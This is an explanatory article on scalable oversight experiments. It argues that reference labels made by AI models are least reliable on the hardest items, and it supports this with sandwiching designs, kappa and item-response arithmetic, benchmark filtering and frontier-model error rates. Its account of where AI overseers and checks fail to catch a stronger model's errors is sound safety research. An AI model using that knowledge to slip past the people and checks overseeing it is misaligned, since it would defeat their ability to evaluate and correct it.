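# Why AI-Made Reference Labels Fail on the Hardest Items in Oversight Experiments

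## Model-made reference labels in oversight experiments

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. Supervising a model means giving it feedback in the form of labels for its answers, rewards during training, or written critiques. Most proposed methods give the supervisor some help from AI. Researchers test a method by running an oversight experiment, in which an overseer uses the method to judge a stronger model's work and the researchers count how often the judgments are right. The overseer is either a person who could not do the task reliably alone or a weaker model standing in for such a person.

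Counting requires a reference label for each item, which is the answer or verdict that the researchers treat as correct. The label may come from a human expert or a benchmark's published key. If a strong AI model supplies it, the label is called a model reference.

### The sandwiching design

The best-known design for such experiments is called sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in a 2021 essay on the AI Alignment Forum. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues worked out the design in detail and ran a small version.

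Oversight matters most on tasks where a model outperforms every human, but on those tasks no one could tell whether the oversight had succeeded. So researchers pick a task where the model already does better than a typical person but worse than a specialist. This design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

The design involves non-experts, a model and experts. The non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but they lack the skill or knowledge to do it or check a model's work on it without help. The model has most of the skill and knowledge the task requires but does not reliably apply them. The experts can judge the result, but they take no part until the end, and the non-experts may not use anything from them, including anything the experts wrote beforehand.

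Cotra uses medical advice as an example. A group of non-clinicians tries to get a language model to give only sound advice, without help from clinicians or medical textbooks. They might ask the same question in many ways and keep the answers that the model gives consistently and for sensible reasons. Once they are satisfied, clinicians judge the model's advice. If the clinicians find it bad, the researchers change the oversight method and repeat the experiment. They hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, so that people can later use it where no expert exists to correct them.

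This loop depends on the experts being right in the last step. The design allows for errors by the non-experts, which it measures, and by the model, which is meant to be unreliable. But an expert's error directly affects the score, and no one else in the experiment is there to catch it.

Bowman and colleagues used no experts in their experiment and instead scored participants against published answers, a substitution they call "Labels in Place of Experts". The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks, 100 from each: MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories about 5,000 words long, here under a five-minute limit. People who could chat with a language model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Without experts, however, researchers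 cannot measure as precisely how well the task could have gone under the best supervision.

### Why a model takes the expert's place

An answer key exists only for questions that somebody has already answered. Researchers studying oversight on new or open-ended work therefore need new labels, and experts are expensive. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, contrasts expert ratings, which are costly and hard to scale, with a language model's ratings, which are fast and cheap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also call human annotation slow and expensive, and they see this as the reason it is attractive to have models annotate training data and score outputs.

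Money does not always solve this problem, because experts specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder, and there may be no single person who can answer a question that crosses several fields. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from this shortage, in which one specialist can often reliably say only that a particular option is wrong.

Researchers also replace the non-expert with a weaker model, because an experiment can take an hour without human participants and a week with them. This raises questions about realism, but researchers can still find the weaker model's mistakes by comparing its answers with the reference labels. When a strong model replaces the expert, its mistakes are in the reference labels, so that comparison can't reveal them.

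### Four sources of reference labels

Human judgment is the original source of reference labels. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study of fact-checking at Google DeepMind, used it throughout. The study tested whether people and an AI system together could check the output of Google's Gemini models better than either could alone. High-quality human raters had marked each of 1,918 sentences as accurate or inaccurate, and the study used those marks as its reference labels. Jain and colleagues had people judge single sentences rather than whole responses because good labels were easier to collect that way.

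A benchmark key is a set of labels that is made once and then reused. Two of the best-known oversight studies after Bowman's used the labels that came with existing datasets: Burns and colleagues (2023), on training strong models with weak supervisors, and Kenton and colleagues (2024), on debates before weak judges. Keys contain errors too, and careful experimenters screen for them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than forty candidate benchmarks for a study of how often human raters can correct an AI's mistakes. They required label accuracy of at least 90%, with labels from experts or a curated key. A common reason for rejecting a benchmark was that it relied on an unvalidated LLM judge, a language model used as a grader. Model-made references are therefore common enough in the available benchmarks to hinder researchers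 who want to avoid them. Even the 90% requirement allows one label in ten to be wrong, which is nearly as large as the share of items of most interest to the study, the 12.7% on which the human raters were right and the AI was wrong.

Mechanical checks compute the reference label. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic's arguments help a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions. It used 976 programming problems, checked by running each program on test cases, and 120 abstract puzzles, checked by comparing each grid with a hidden target. Even these labels can depend on a model. A language model generated test cases for the programming problems, and a wrong program may pass if the tests are weak.

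The CodeNames testbed doesn't need model-made labels because it can compute the true score of every clue. In the party game CodeNames, one player gives a clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. In the testbed, a language model gives the clue, and the partner is a fixed program that ranks the words by their similarity to the clue and guesses down the list until it hits a bad word. The clue's true score is the number of good words the program reaches first. The overseers are also short programs, each with a deliberate flaw, such as neglecting some of the bad words. Without its flaw, an overseer would compute the true score exactly, so the experimenters know what a perfect judge would have concluded in all 4,096 test games, including the hard ones. This approach has limited scope because few tasks that people care about have a formula for success. Elasky and colleagues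 acknowledge this limit for code and puzzles, and treat it as an open hypothesis that their findings carry over to work that no program can check.

Models, the remaining source, have no such limit of scope. They will produce a label for anything.

### Answering and grading

A model used in place of an expert can either answer the question itself or grade someone else's answer. If it answers the question, the researchers then compare the overseer's answer with the model's.

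Models that answer the questions and models that grade answers fail in different ways. When an answering model is wrong, the experiment penalizes a correct overseer and credits one who makes the same mistake. A grading model has a worked answer to check, so it may spot an error in a problem it could not have solved, but it may also accept a bad answer that reads well.

Goel and colleagues tested how models grade answers without a reference solution. They gave a large set of models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard questions in 14 fields, once as multiple choice and once as free text. They scored the multiple-choice answers against the answer key and had other models grade the free-text answers from their own knowledge. One of these judges, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted 71% of the free-text answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model from its own family that had answered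 41% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. It accepted 67% from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had answered 51% correctly. Because the two formats differ, the gap between 41% and 71% is not an exact measure of the judge's error, but the judge also ranked the two models in the wrong order.

Many graders work from a reference solution or a rubric (a list of points to look for). Much of the difficulty then shifts to writing the rubric, which a model may also do.

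### How experimenters check a model reference

In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) ran a sandwiching experiment in which models played all three roles. The task was to write a product requirements document, the specification from which developers build a website. DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert, who has a particular site in mind but opens with one vague request. A stronger model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked it questions and drafted the document. Qwen3-235B, as the expert, then marked which requirements on a list the draft satisfied, and the share satisfied was the score. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the researchers' own questioning method averaged 0.554 over 37 test cases, against 0.359 for ordinary conversation, which is the 54% improvement they report. Models had also written the lists of requirements and the target documents, which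 they based on real websites.

To check the grader, Zhou and colleagues compared Qwen3-235B with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 80 evaluation tasks, and pairwise agreement among the three ranged from 0.874 to 0.901. They also had human annotators review the requirements, and the annotators judged 0.5% of them unreasonable. Neither check compared the grader's verdict on a draft with a human's verdict on the same draft. The three models can agree because they are all right or because they share an error, and Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The human review showed that the requirements were reasonable, but it didn't test whether the grader's verdicts were correct.

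Human judges scored the finished websites that could be deployed and also favoured the new method, which gives some independent support for the direction of the result. Oddly, DeepSeek-R1, the stand-in for the non-expert, was tested more strictly. Zhou and colleagues compared its replies directly with human ones on 272 samples. The annotators agreed with each other at a rate of 0.722, and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with them at a rate of 0.677.

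Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a benchmark of 54 directories of source files that measures how well an AI judge rates code quality. Senior engineers scored 15 of the directories and settled their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 of the engineers' on average, and used it to label the other 39. The reference labels for nearly three quarters of the benchmark are therefore a model's estimates of what the engineers would have given. The 0.3 figure covers only the 15 directories used for tuning, and the model's error on the other 39 can't be measured because the engineers didn't score them.

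Wahi is candid about all this. He or she argues against letting a language model make the final decision about what is correct, but a model makes that decision for most items in the paper's own benchmark because the benchmark could not have been built otherwise.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses a better check. It is a science benchmark and doesn't test an overseer, but model judges supply some of its scores. Five domain experts relabelled a sample of the judges' decisions without seeing the judge's label or which model had produced the answer. Agreement between judge and expert fell within the range of agreement between experts. How reassuring this is depends on how well the experts agree with each other, but the check does compare the model with the people it replaces, on the same items.

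### Cohen's kappa

All of these checks end in a figure for agreement or average error. Kim observes that researchers who replace human ratings with a model's typically offer agreement figures as their justification and little else. Plain agreement flatters the model when one label is much more common than the other, because two parties who both say "correct" most of the time will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

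$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, the share of items on which the two parties give the same label. $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, which is the product of the rates at which the two parties use each label, summed over all labels. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose an expert and a model each grade the same 100 answers, and each accepts 90 and rejects 10. They agree on 88 answers, accepting 84 and rejecting 4, so $p_o$ is 0.88. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. Despite the 88% agreement, the model rejected only four of the ten answers that the expert rejected. If both had accepted 50 and rejected 50, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 88% would have given a kappa of 0.76.

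Model-made reference labels are least reliable on the hardest items, which are often the ones an oversight experiment is meant to study. A single agreement figure for the whole set, even when corrected for chance, can be high while the labels on those items are wrong.

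## Why a model's errors gather on the hardest items

Item response theory gives a formula for how a test-taker's chance of answering correctly falls as questions get harder. It comes from psychometrics, the study of mental tests, where it separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. AI researchers now apply it with language models as the test-takers and benchmark questions as the items.

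The simplest version is the Rasch model, which dates from 1960. It gives each test-taker one number for ability and each item one number for difficulty, both on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

If a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the model's chance of being right is exactly one half. The model errs on about 5% of items three units below its ability and about 95% of items three units above it. The range between them is the model's edge of competence, where its chance of being right falls from about 95% to about 5% as items get harder.

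On a multiple-choice question, even a test-taker who knows nothing will sometimes be right. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses a variant that allows for this with a guessing floor, $c$. Leaving out a further term for how sharply each item separates strong from weak test-takers, it reads:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + (1 - c)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

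With four options and blind guessing, $c$ is 0.25.

| Ability minus difficulty | Error, open answer | Error, four options |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 4% |
| 1 | 27% | 20% |
| 0 | 50% | 38% |
| −1 | 73% | 55% |
| −3 | 95% | 71% |

The guessing floor lowers the error rate at every difficulty, but the error rate still rises as items get harder. If the label is a verdict of correct or incorrect, the floor is 0.5, and on items far beyond the model's ability its labels are about as accurate as random guesses.

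It is partly true by definition that models fail on difficult items, because researchers usually estimate difficulty from which models got which items right, as *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) does. The claim is informative only if one ordering of the items holds for many models. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, fitted the Rasch model to 25 benchmarks. For most of these they used 12 models, from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and the difficulty estimates stayed stable when they left out one model at a time. This suggests that a single difficulty scale works tolerably well within a benchmark.

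### Items the overseer gets wrong

The items that affect an experiment's results more than others tend to be ones on which the reference is weak. Suppose that 60% of an experiment's items have difficulty 0, 30% have difficulty 2 and 10% have difficulty 4. The model reference has ability 3 and the overseer has ability 0. The answers are open-ended, so there is no guessing floor. At any difficulty, the reference and the overseer err independently, so the chance that both are wrong is the product of their error rates.

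| Difficulty | Share of items | Reference wrong | Overseer wrong | Both wrong, as a share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 4.7% | 50.0% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 30% | 26.9% | 88.1% | 7.1% |
| 4 | 10% | 73.1% | 98.2% | 7.2% |
| All | 100% | 18.2% | 66.2% | 15.7% |

The reference labels are wrong on 18% of items. The hardest 10% of items account for 40% of those errors, and the easiest 60% account for only 16%.

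The overseer is wrong on 66.2% of items, and both the overseer and the reference are wrong on 15.7%. The reference is therefore wrong on 24% of the items the overseer gets wrong (15.7 / 66.2), compared with about 7% of the items the overseer gets right. No one selected these items for difficulty. Harder items make both more likely to err, so their errors tend to fall on the same items even though neither influences the other.

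The rise from 18% to 24% is modest because this overseer is weak. It gets half of even the easiest items wrong, so easy items still make up 45% of its mistakes. An overseer of ability 2 would be wrong on only 31% of items, but the reference would also be wrong on 35% of those items. The field aims to improve overseers, but as an overseer improves, a larger share of its remaining mistakes fall where the reference is unreliable.

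### Items on which the reference and the overseen model disagree

Oversight experiments also depend on cases where the overseen model is wrong, since the overseer should catch those errors. A researcher who uses model-made labels as the reference finds these cases by looking for items where the reference and the overseen model disagree.

Suppose the reference is wrong on 100 of 1,000 items with binary labels, the overseen model is wrong on 200, and their errors are independent. Both are then wrong on 20 items (10% of 200), and because there are only two labels, they agree on those 20. That leaves 80 items on which only the reference is wrong and 180 on which only the overseen model is wrong. They disagree on these 260 items (26% of the total), and the reference is wrong on 80 of them (31%).

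So a reference that is right 90% of the time is wrong in nearly a third of its disagreements with the overseen model, which are the cases that look like the model's mistakes. It is wrong in only 20 of the 740 agreements, or less than 3%.

If $r$ is the reference's error rate and $m$ the overseen model's, the reference's share of the blame for disagreements is

$$\frac{r(1-m)}{r(1-m) + m(1-r)}$$

When the model under oversight and the reference have equal error rates, the reference is wrong in half of their disagreements, however accurate both are. If the model is wrong on 5% of items and the reference on 10%, the reference is wrong in 68% of disagreements. The reference therefore has to be considerably more accurate than the model, which is hard to achieve when the model is among the strongest available.

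Independence is a strong assumption, and Goel and colleagues' finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes is evidence against it. If the overseen model gives the same wrong label on 50 of the reference's 100 errors, the reference and the model disagree on 200 items, and the reference is wrong on 25% of them instead of 31%. But the number of wrong labels among the agreements rises from 20 to 50. If all 100 errors are shared, the reference is right in every disagreement, and all 100 wrong labels are on items where the two agree, which no one has a reason to check.

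*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) illustrates how often models can make the same error. It tested 16 model configurations three times each. Three of the worst-scoring problems remained after it removed those whose reference answers or wording might be at fault. On one, about effective gravity, 27 of the 48 runs returned the same wrong value, so a majority vote among the models would have made that value the reference label. On another, 21 runs dropped the same term from a formula.

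### Why experiments need items that are hard for the overseer

A researcher could avoid most of these errors by using easy items, but easy items can't show whether a method of oversight works.

Suppose that unassisted overseers have ability 0 and that assistance raises it to 2. On items of difficulty −4, unassisted overseers are right 98.2% of the time and assisted ones 99.8%. Only a very large study would detect that difference. On items of difficulty 1, the figures are 27% and 73%. On items of difficulty 6, both groups nearly always fail, so the difference is again small. The most informative items have a difficulty halfway between the two abilities.

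An experiment doesn't always need the hardest items. A reference of ability 3 errs on 12% of items at difficulty 1, which may be tolerable. But if overseers start at ability 2 and assistance raises them to 4, the items that best distinguish assisted from unassisted overseers have difficulty 3, where the same reference is wrong half the time. The problem is worst in experiments with skilled overseers and effective assistance.

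Sun and colleagues similarly point out that two models that perform alike on easy questions but differently on hard ones can look almost tied on a benchmark of mostly easy questions. They also prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty where the benchmark has no questions, rerunning the benchmark any number of times is not guaranteed to detect the improvement. They study model rankings and training progress, but their argument also applies to oversight experiments because an overseer's score is also an average over items. An experiment must therefore include hard items to detect assistance that helps only on those items.

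If a researcher drops the easiest 60% of items from the three-level example because they don't distinguish between participants, the reference's error rate rises from 18% to 38%.

### Questions filtered against models

Benchmark builders often make this selection before an oversight researcher uses the benchmark, by discarding questions that current models answer correctly. A well-known case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, mostly written by professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that each question was tested before submission on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and that text-only questions were also tested on o1-mini and o1-preview. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question passed if at most one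 model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. More than 70,000 logged attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that passed and went on to human reviewers.

In the three-level example, suppose we filter the items by having a model of ability 3 try each one once and keeping only those it gets wrong. The share of items at difficulty 4 rises from 10% to 40%. A different model of ability 3, making independent errors, is wrong on 18% of the original items and 42% of the remaining ones. For a model of ability 5, the error rate rises from just under 5% to 13%. The filter therefore adds the most errors to references whose ability is close to that of the filter model. The filter model itself would be the worst reference, because it would be wrong on every remaining item if it always gave the same answers.

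A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, and Phan and colleagues cite this to explain why the filter models scored above zero on the finished benchmark. GPT-4o reached 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Models not used in the filter did little better, with Grok 2 at 3.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking at 6.6%. Much stronger models have replaced these since the benchmark's release in early 2025, but the pattern fits a common scale of difficulty, on which models of similar ability tend to fail the same questions. The models also often stated high confidence in wrong answers, so a researcher using them as references could not have relied on their confidence to find the bad labels.

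General ability may not fully explain a model's errors on the hardest items. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language-understanding datasets with 18 models and then tested the same 18 on the remaining items. Nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking when it shared a pretrained model with the filter. These models are small by current standards, but the result suggests that reference labels from a model in the filter model's family may be less accurate than that model's general ability would predict.

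Filtering also concentrates errors in the answer key. A filter keeps the questions on which the key and the model disagree, so the arithmetic of the 1,000 items applies again, with the key in the reference's place. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose 50,000 validation images people have relabelled twice. By one of these relabellings, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, rising to 28% among the images that a single standard classifier gets wrong and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers get wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 images were correctly labelled pictures of one object, the kind of hard item a benchmark builder would want.

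Guo studied images, so the rates for text may differ. Not every filtered benchmark has a bad answer key. ImageNet-A was built with a similar filter, but human annotators then selected clear pictures of single objects, and Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. Careful human review can apparently remove many of the wrong labels. For Humanity's Last Exam, reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, though the organisers later ran audits and invited error reports.

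*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long software tasks for AI agents, includes tasks that none of 19 models completed in five attempts each. The failures alone don't show whether such a task is too hard or its instructions omit something that the grader checks. Those 95 failures per task are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the 19 models come from only about seven independent training pipelines. If each pipeline counts as one observation, the data are compatible with up to a 35% chance that a model from a new pipeline could pass.

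*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) filtered in the opposite direction, keeping only problems that GPT-5 could solve and treating agreement between models as a stand-in for the truth. That makes sense for its purpose, which was to train small models that could not have solved the discarded problems anyway. In an oversight experiment, the same filter would remove the items of most interest. In the three-level example, keeping only the items that two independent models of ability 3 both solve would shrink the hardest group from 10% of the set to 1%.

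### Where a single scale of difficulty fails

The Rasch model assumes that the chance of success rises equally steeply with ability on every item. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested this on eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a correct answer, and found that the steepness varied roughly tenfold within each one. In the formula, steepness multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty. Lowering it from 1 to 0.3 raises a reference's error rate on items three units below its ability from 5% to 29%. A reference will therefore make some of its errors on items that count as easy for it.

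Adding a steepness term still leaves all models in one order, with the more capable model more likely to succeed on every item. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) drops that assumption. It places models and items in a shared space, where the distance between a model and an item affects the chance of success. A strong model can then be a poor reference for some kinds of questions that weaker models handle well.

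A model's ability can also change with the form of the question. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) assigns each question the same difficulty in every translation but gives a model a separate ability for each prompt language. The difficulty at which a model starts to fail therefore depends on the setting, and a reference that has proved reliable in English may be less so in another language.

The most troublesome cases for oversight are those that people find easy and models find hard. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had eight human raters and 17 open-weight models score 1,600 news summaries on four qualities. They then measured how far each score strayed from the score expected given the summary's quality and the rater's strictness. People and models agreed moderately on which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.37), but only weakly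 on which judgments were difficult (0.145). Models had particular trouble judging consistency, meaning whether a summary is faithful to its source. By this measure, 75% of consistency judgments were hard for models and 51% were hard for people. Coherence was harder for people, with 57% of judgments hard for them and 35% hard for models.

The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and scattered scores are not necessarily wrong. Still, the mismatch persisted when Cong and colleagues compared only the larger models with only the expert raters. If it also holds for stronger models and for right-or-wrong labels, a researcher who ranks items by how hard people find them will miss some of the errors in the reference labels. Those errors would fall on items the overseer is likely to get right, and the experiment would mark the overseer's correct answers as wrong.

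Tools and extra computation help the reference. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) defines ability only within a given subject area and testing procedure, so a model with web search effectively has a different ability from the same model without it. Phan and colleagues used this difference to flag any question that a model answered correctly with search but incorrectly without it, and human auditors then removed those with easily found answers. They also report that models that reason at length before answering scored higher than the others but used far more computation.

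A researcher can therefore improve a model reference by giving it tools and time that the overseer lacks. If this raises the reference's ability from 3 to 5 in the three-level example, its error rate falls from 18% to just under 5% overall, and from 24% to 6% on the items that the overseer gets wrong. The overall error rate returns to 18% if researchers respond to stronger models by making every item two units harder.

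## How often frontier models are wrong on graduate-level and research-level questions

Benchmark builders have written harder questions as models have improved, so a model's error rate now depends heavily on which questions a researcher picks. As of autumn 2026, the strongest models are wrong on about 4% of a well-known set of graduate-level science questions and on nearly 40% of a set that experts wrote to defeat models. The best of five models tested on 68 open mathematics problems solved two.

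If a model labels a benchmark's items, its error rate is 100% minus its benchmark score, so a model that scores 96% would mislabel 4% of them. This holds only if the answer key is right and the researcher runs the model with the same setup as in the benchmark test.

Small differences in how a researcher runs a model can greatly change its score. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks and looked for choices in the testing software that changed the scores. One benchmark cut off each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, reached a line break while still reasoning and so returned nothing. Letting it finish and reading only its final answer raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Reference labels collected with a careless script can therefore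 be far worse than the model's published score suggests.

### GPQA and the single expert

GPQA (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were studying for PhDs wrote the questions, and other experts in the same field answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, not far above chance, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could search the web.

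Model developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Rein and colleagues chose these mainly because the experts agreed with the key and most of the non-experts got them wrong. In the table OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model scored 96%, which means it disagreed with the key on about eight questions.

Experts scored about 81% on Diamond in the original study, but that figure is inflated because the questions were selected partly on whether experts answered them correctly. OpenAI got a fairer comparison in 2024 by recruiting new experts with PhDs to answer the same questions. They scored about 70%. Measured against the answer key, a single expert would therefore mislabel about 30 of every 100 questions, compared with 4 for Astra. For questions of this kind, a researcher choosing between one expert and a frontier model should now probably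 choose the model.

The comparison favors the model more than it appears to. Astra's score comes from its own developer, and the questions have been public since 2023, so some may have been in its training data. The experts were also answering someone else's questions without preparation. More work went into the answer key, because each question's writer knew the answer in advance and revised the question after other experts had tried it. A model that beats one expert answering alone may still do worse than several experts who can argue with each other. But experimenters who replace the expert tier with a model are often saving the cost of a single expert working alone, and on GPQA this no longer lowers accuracy.

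Sandwiching needs a model that does worse than a specialist. Rein and colleagues built GPQA partly for such oversight research, but current frontier models no longer score between the non-experts and the experts on its questions, so researchers can't run the experiment with them. They can either oversee a weaker model or move to harder questions, where reference labels made by a model are less reliable.

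Harder questions of the familiar type are running out. In a May 2026 newsletter, listed in *AI in math* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, Greg Burnham argued that designers of new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of four features of the classic ones: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who outperform the models. Oversight researchers can hardly give up the experts' advantage, since their experiments rely on it, so the items will have to become longer or harder to grade. Both changes also make a reference label harder to get right.

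### Humanity's Last Exam

Frontier models score lower on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions were filtered against earlier models. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest ask for a short exact answer. Around 14% include an image. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists 2,158 questions in the text-only subset. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has a reported score of 61.4% on that subset, so it disagrees with the answer key on 38.6% of the questions, or about 830.

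Models have improved quickly since the benchmark came out in early 2025, when o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of that year. Zoom lists a score of 55.2% for its own system on the text-only questions in late December 2025. Zoom's score is self-reported and its system could use tools, so the score is not directly comparable with Opus 5.5's.

No single human expert could supply the reference labels for this benchmark either. Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, on subjects ranging from category theory to the syllables of Biblical Hebrew and the tail muscles of hummingbirds. A fair human comparison would need a different specialist for nearly every topic. A model that gets 39% of the answers wrong is a bad reference, but it is tempting to use as one because it may still know more of the answers than any one person.

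### FrontierMath and open problems

Mathematics shows most clearly how error changes with difficulty, because Epoch AI sorts its FrontierMath problems into tiers. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run Python code and use up to a million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) before it submits an answer, which a program compares with the answer key.

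Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 in June 2026 was 88%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In September, the Chinese AI news outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, meaning its problems are too easy to show differences between the best models. Epoch scores models on 41 of the tier's 43 problems (the other two are public), so 97.6% means one wrong answer. With so few problems, one miss is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%. Epoch discloses that OpenAI, which makes Astra, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

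Epoch has since built a harder set from the conjectures of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom report that Bloom picked 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computation and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

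| Question set | Who can answer the questions | Items scored | Astra's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Specialists, about 70% of the time | 198 | 4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Researchers, in hours or days | 41 | 2.4% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | No one, when the set was made | 68 | 97% |

Astra fails less often on Tier 4 than on GPQA, even though GPQA is much easier for people. The difference amounts to very few questions and may be due to chance. Astra could also use code and a large token budget on Tier 4. Epoch had recently corrected the Tier 4 answer key, whereas some of the eight GPQA answers marked wrong may reflect mistakes in that benchmark's key.

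The jump from 2.4% to 97% is far too large for such explanations. The limit of Astra's competence in mathematics seems to lie between problems that a specialist can solve in a few days and problems that nobody has solved. Labels are hard to check in that range because the problems take a lot of work to write, and if they are so hard that nobody has the answer, there is no key to check a model's labels against.

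A failure on the Erdős set is also less harmful than a wrong label. Lean rejects faulty proofs, so when the model fails, the researcher gets no proof and knows that it failed. If the researcher had asked the same model only whether each conjecture was true, it would probably have given verdicts on all 68 that didn't distinguish the two it could prove from the rest.

AI systems are improving quickly on research-level problems too. Epoch AI counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, 2026, including solutions found without AI. Earlier that month, OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and used about three hours of computation for each solution found. By December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) described frontier systems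 as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems.

Finding solutions is a different skill from labelling every item in a set. OpenAI's model produced roughly one manuscript for every five or six problems it attempted. That rate would be extraordinary for a mathematician, but it is poor for a reference, which has to be right about each item it labels. The prompt also told the model to solve the problem even if it was open, which gave it little encouragement to report failure. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the manuscripts, and thezvi notes that all three came from the group without Lean proofs.

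The best reference model also varies by subject. Epoch AI rates Astra highest in mathematics but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A model's low error rate on FrontierMath is therefore weak evidence that its labels for code are accurate.

### Errors in the answer keys

All the error rates for GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath measure how often a model's answer differs from the answer key. Experts who write keys for hard questions work near the limit of their competence, and several audits have found many mistakes in those keys.

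In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. One of its agents and outside experts compared the published answers with peer-reviewed research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) gives the results for the 321 text-only questions. The literature directly contradicted an estimated 29 ± 3.7% of the answers and supported about 50%, and the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

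One question asked which noble gas made up the smallest share of terrestrial matter in 2002, and the key gave oganesson. FutureHouse objected that laboratories have made only five atoms of oganesson, that chemists expect it to be a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that gave a different answer would have scored zero, even though its answer might have reflected better chemistry than the key.

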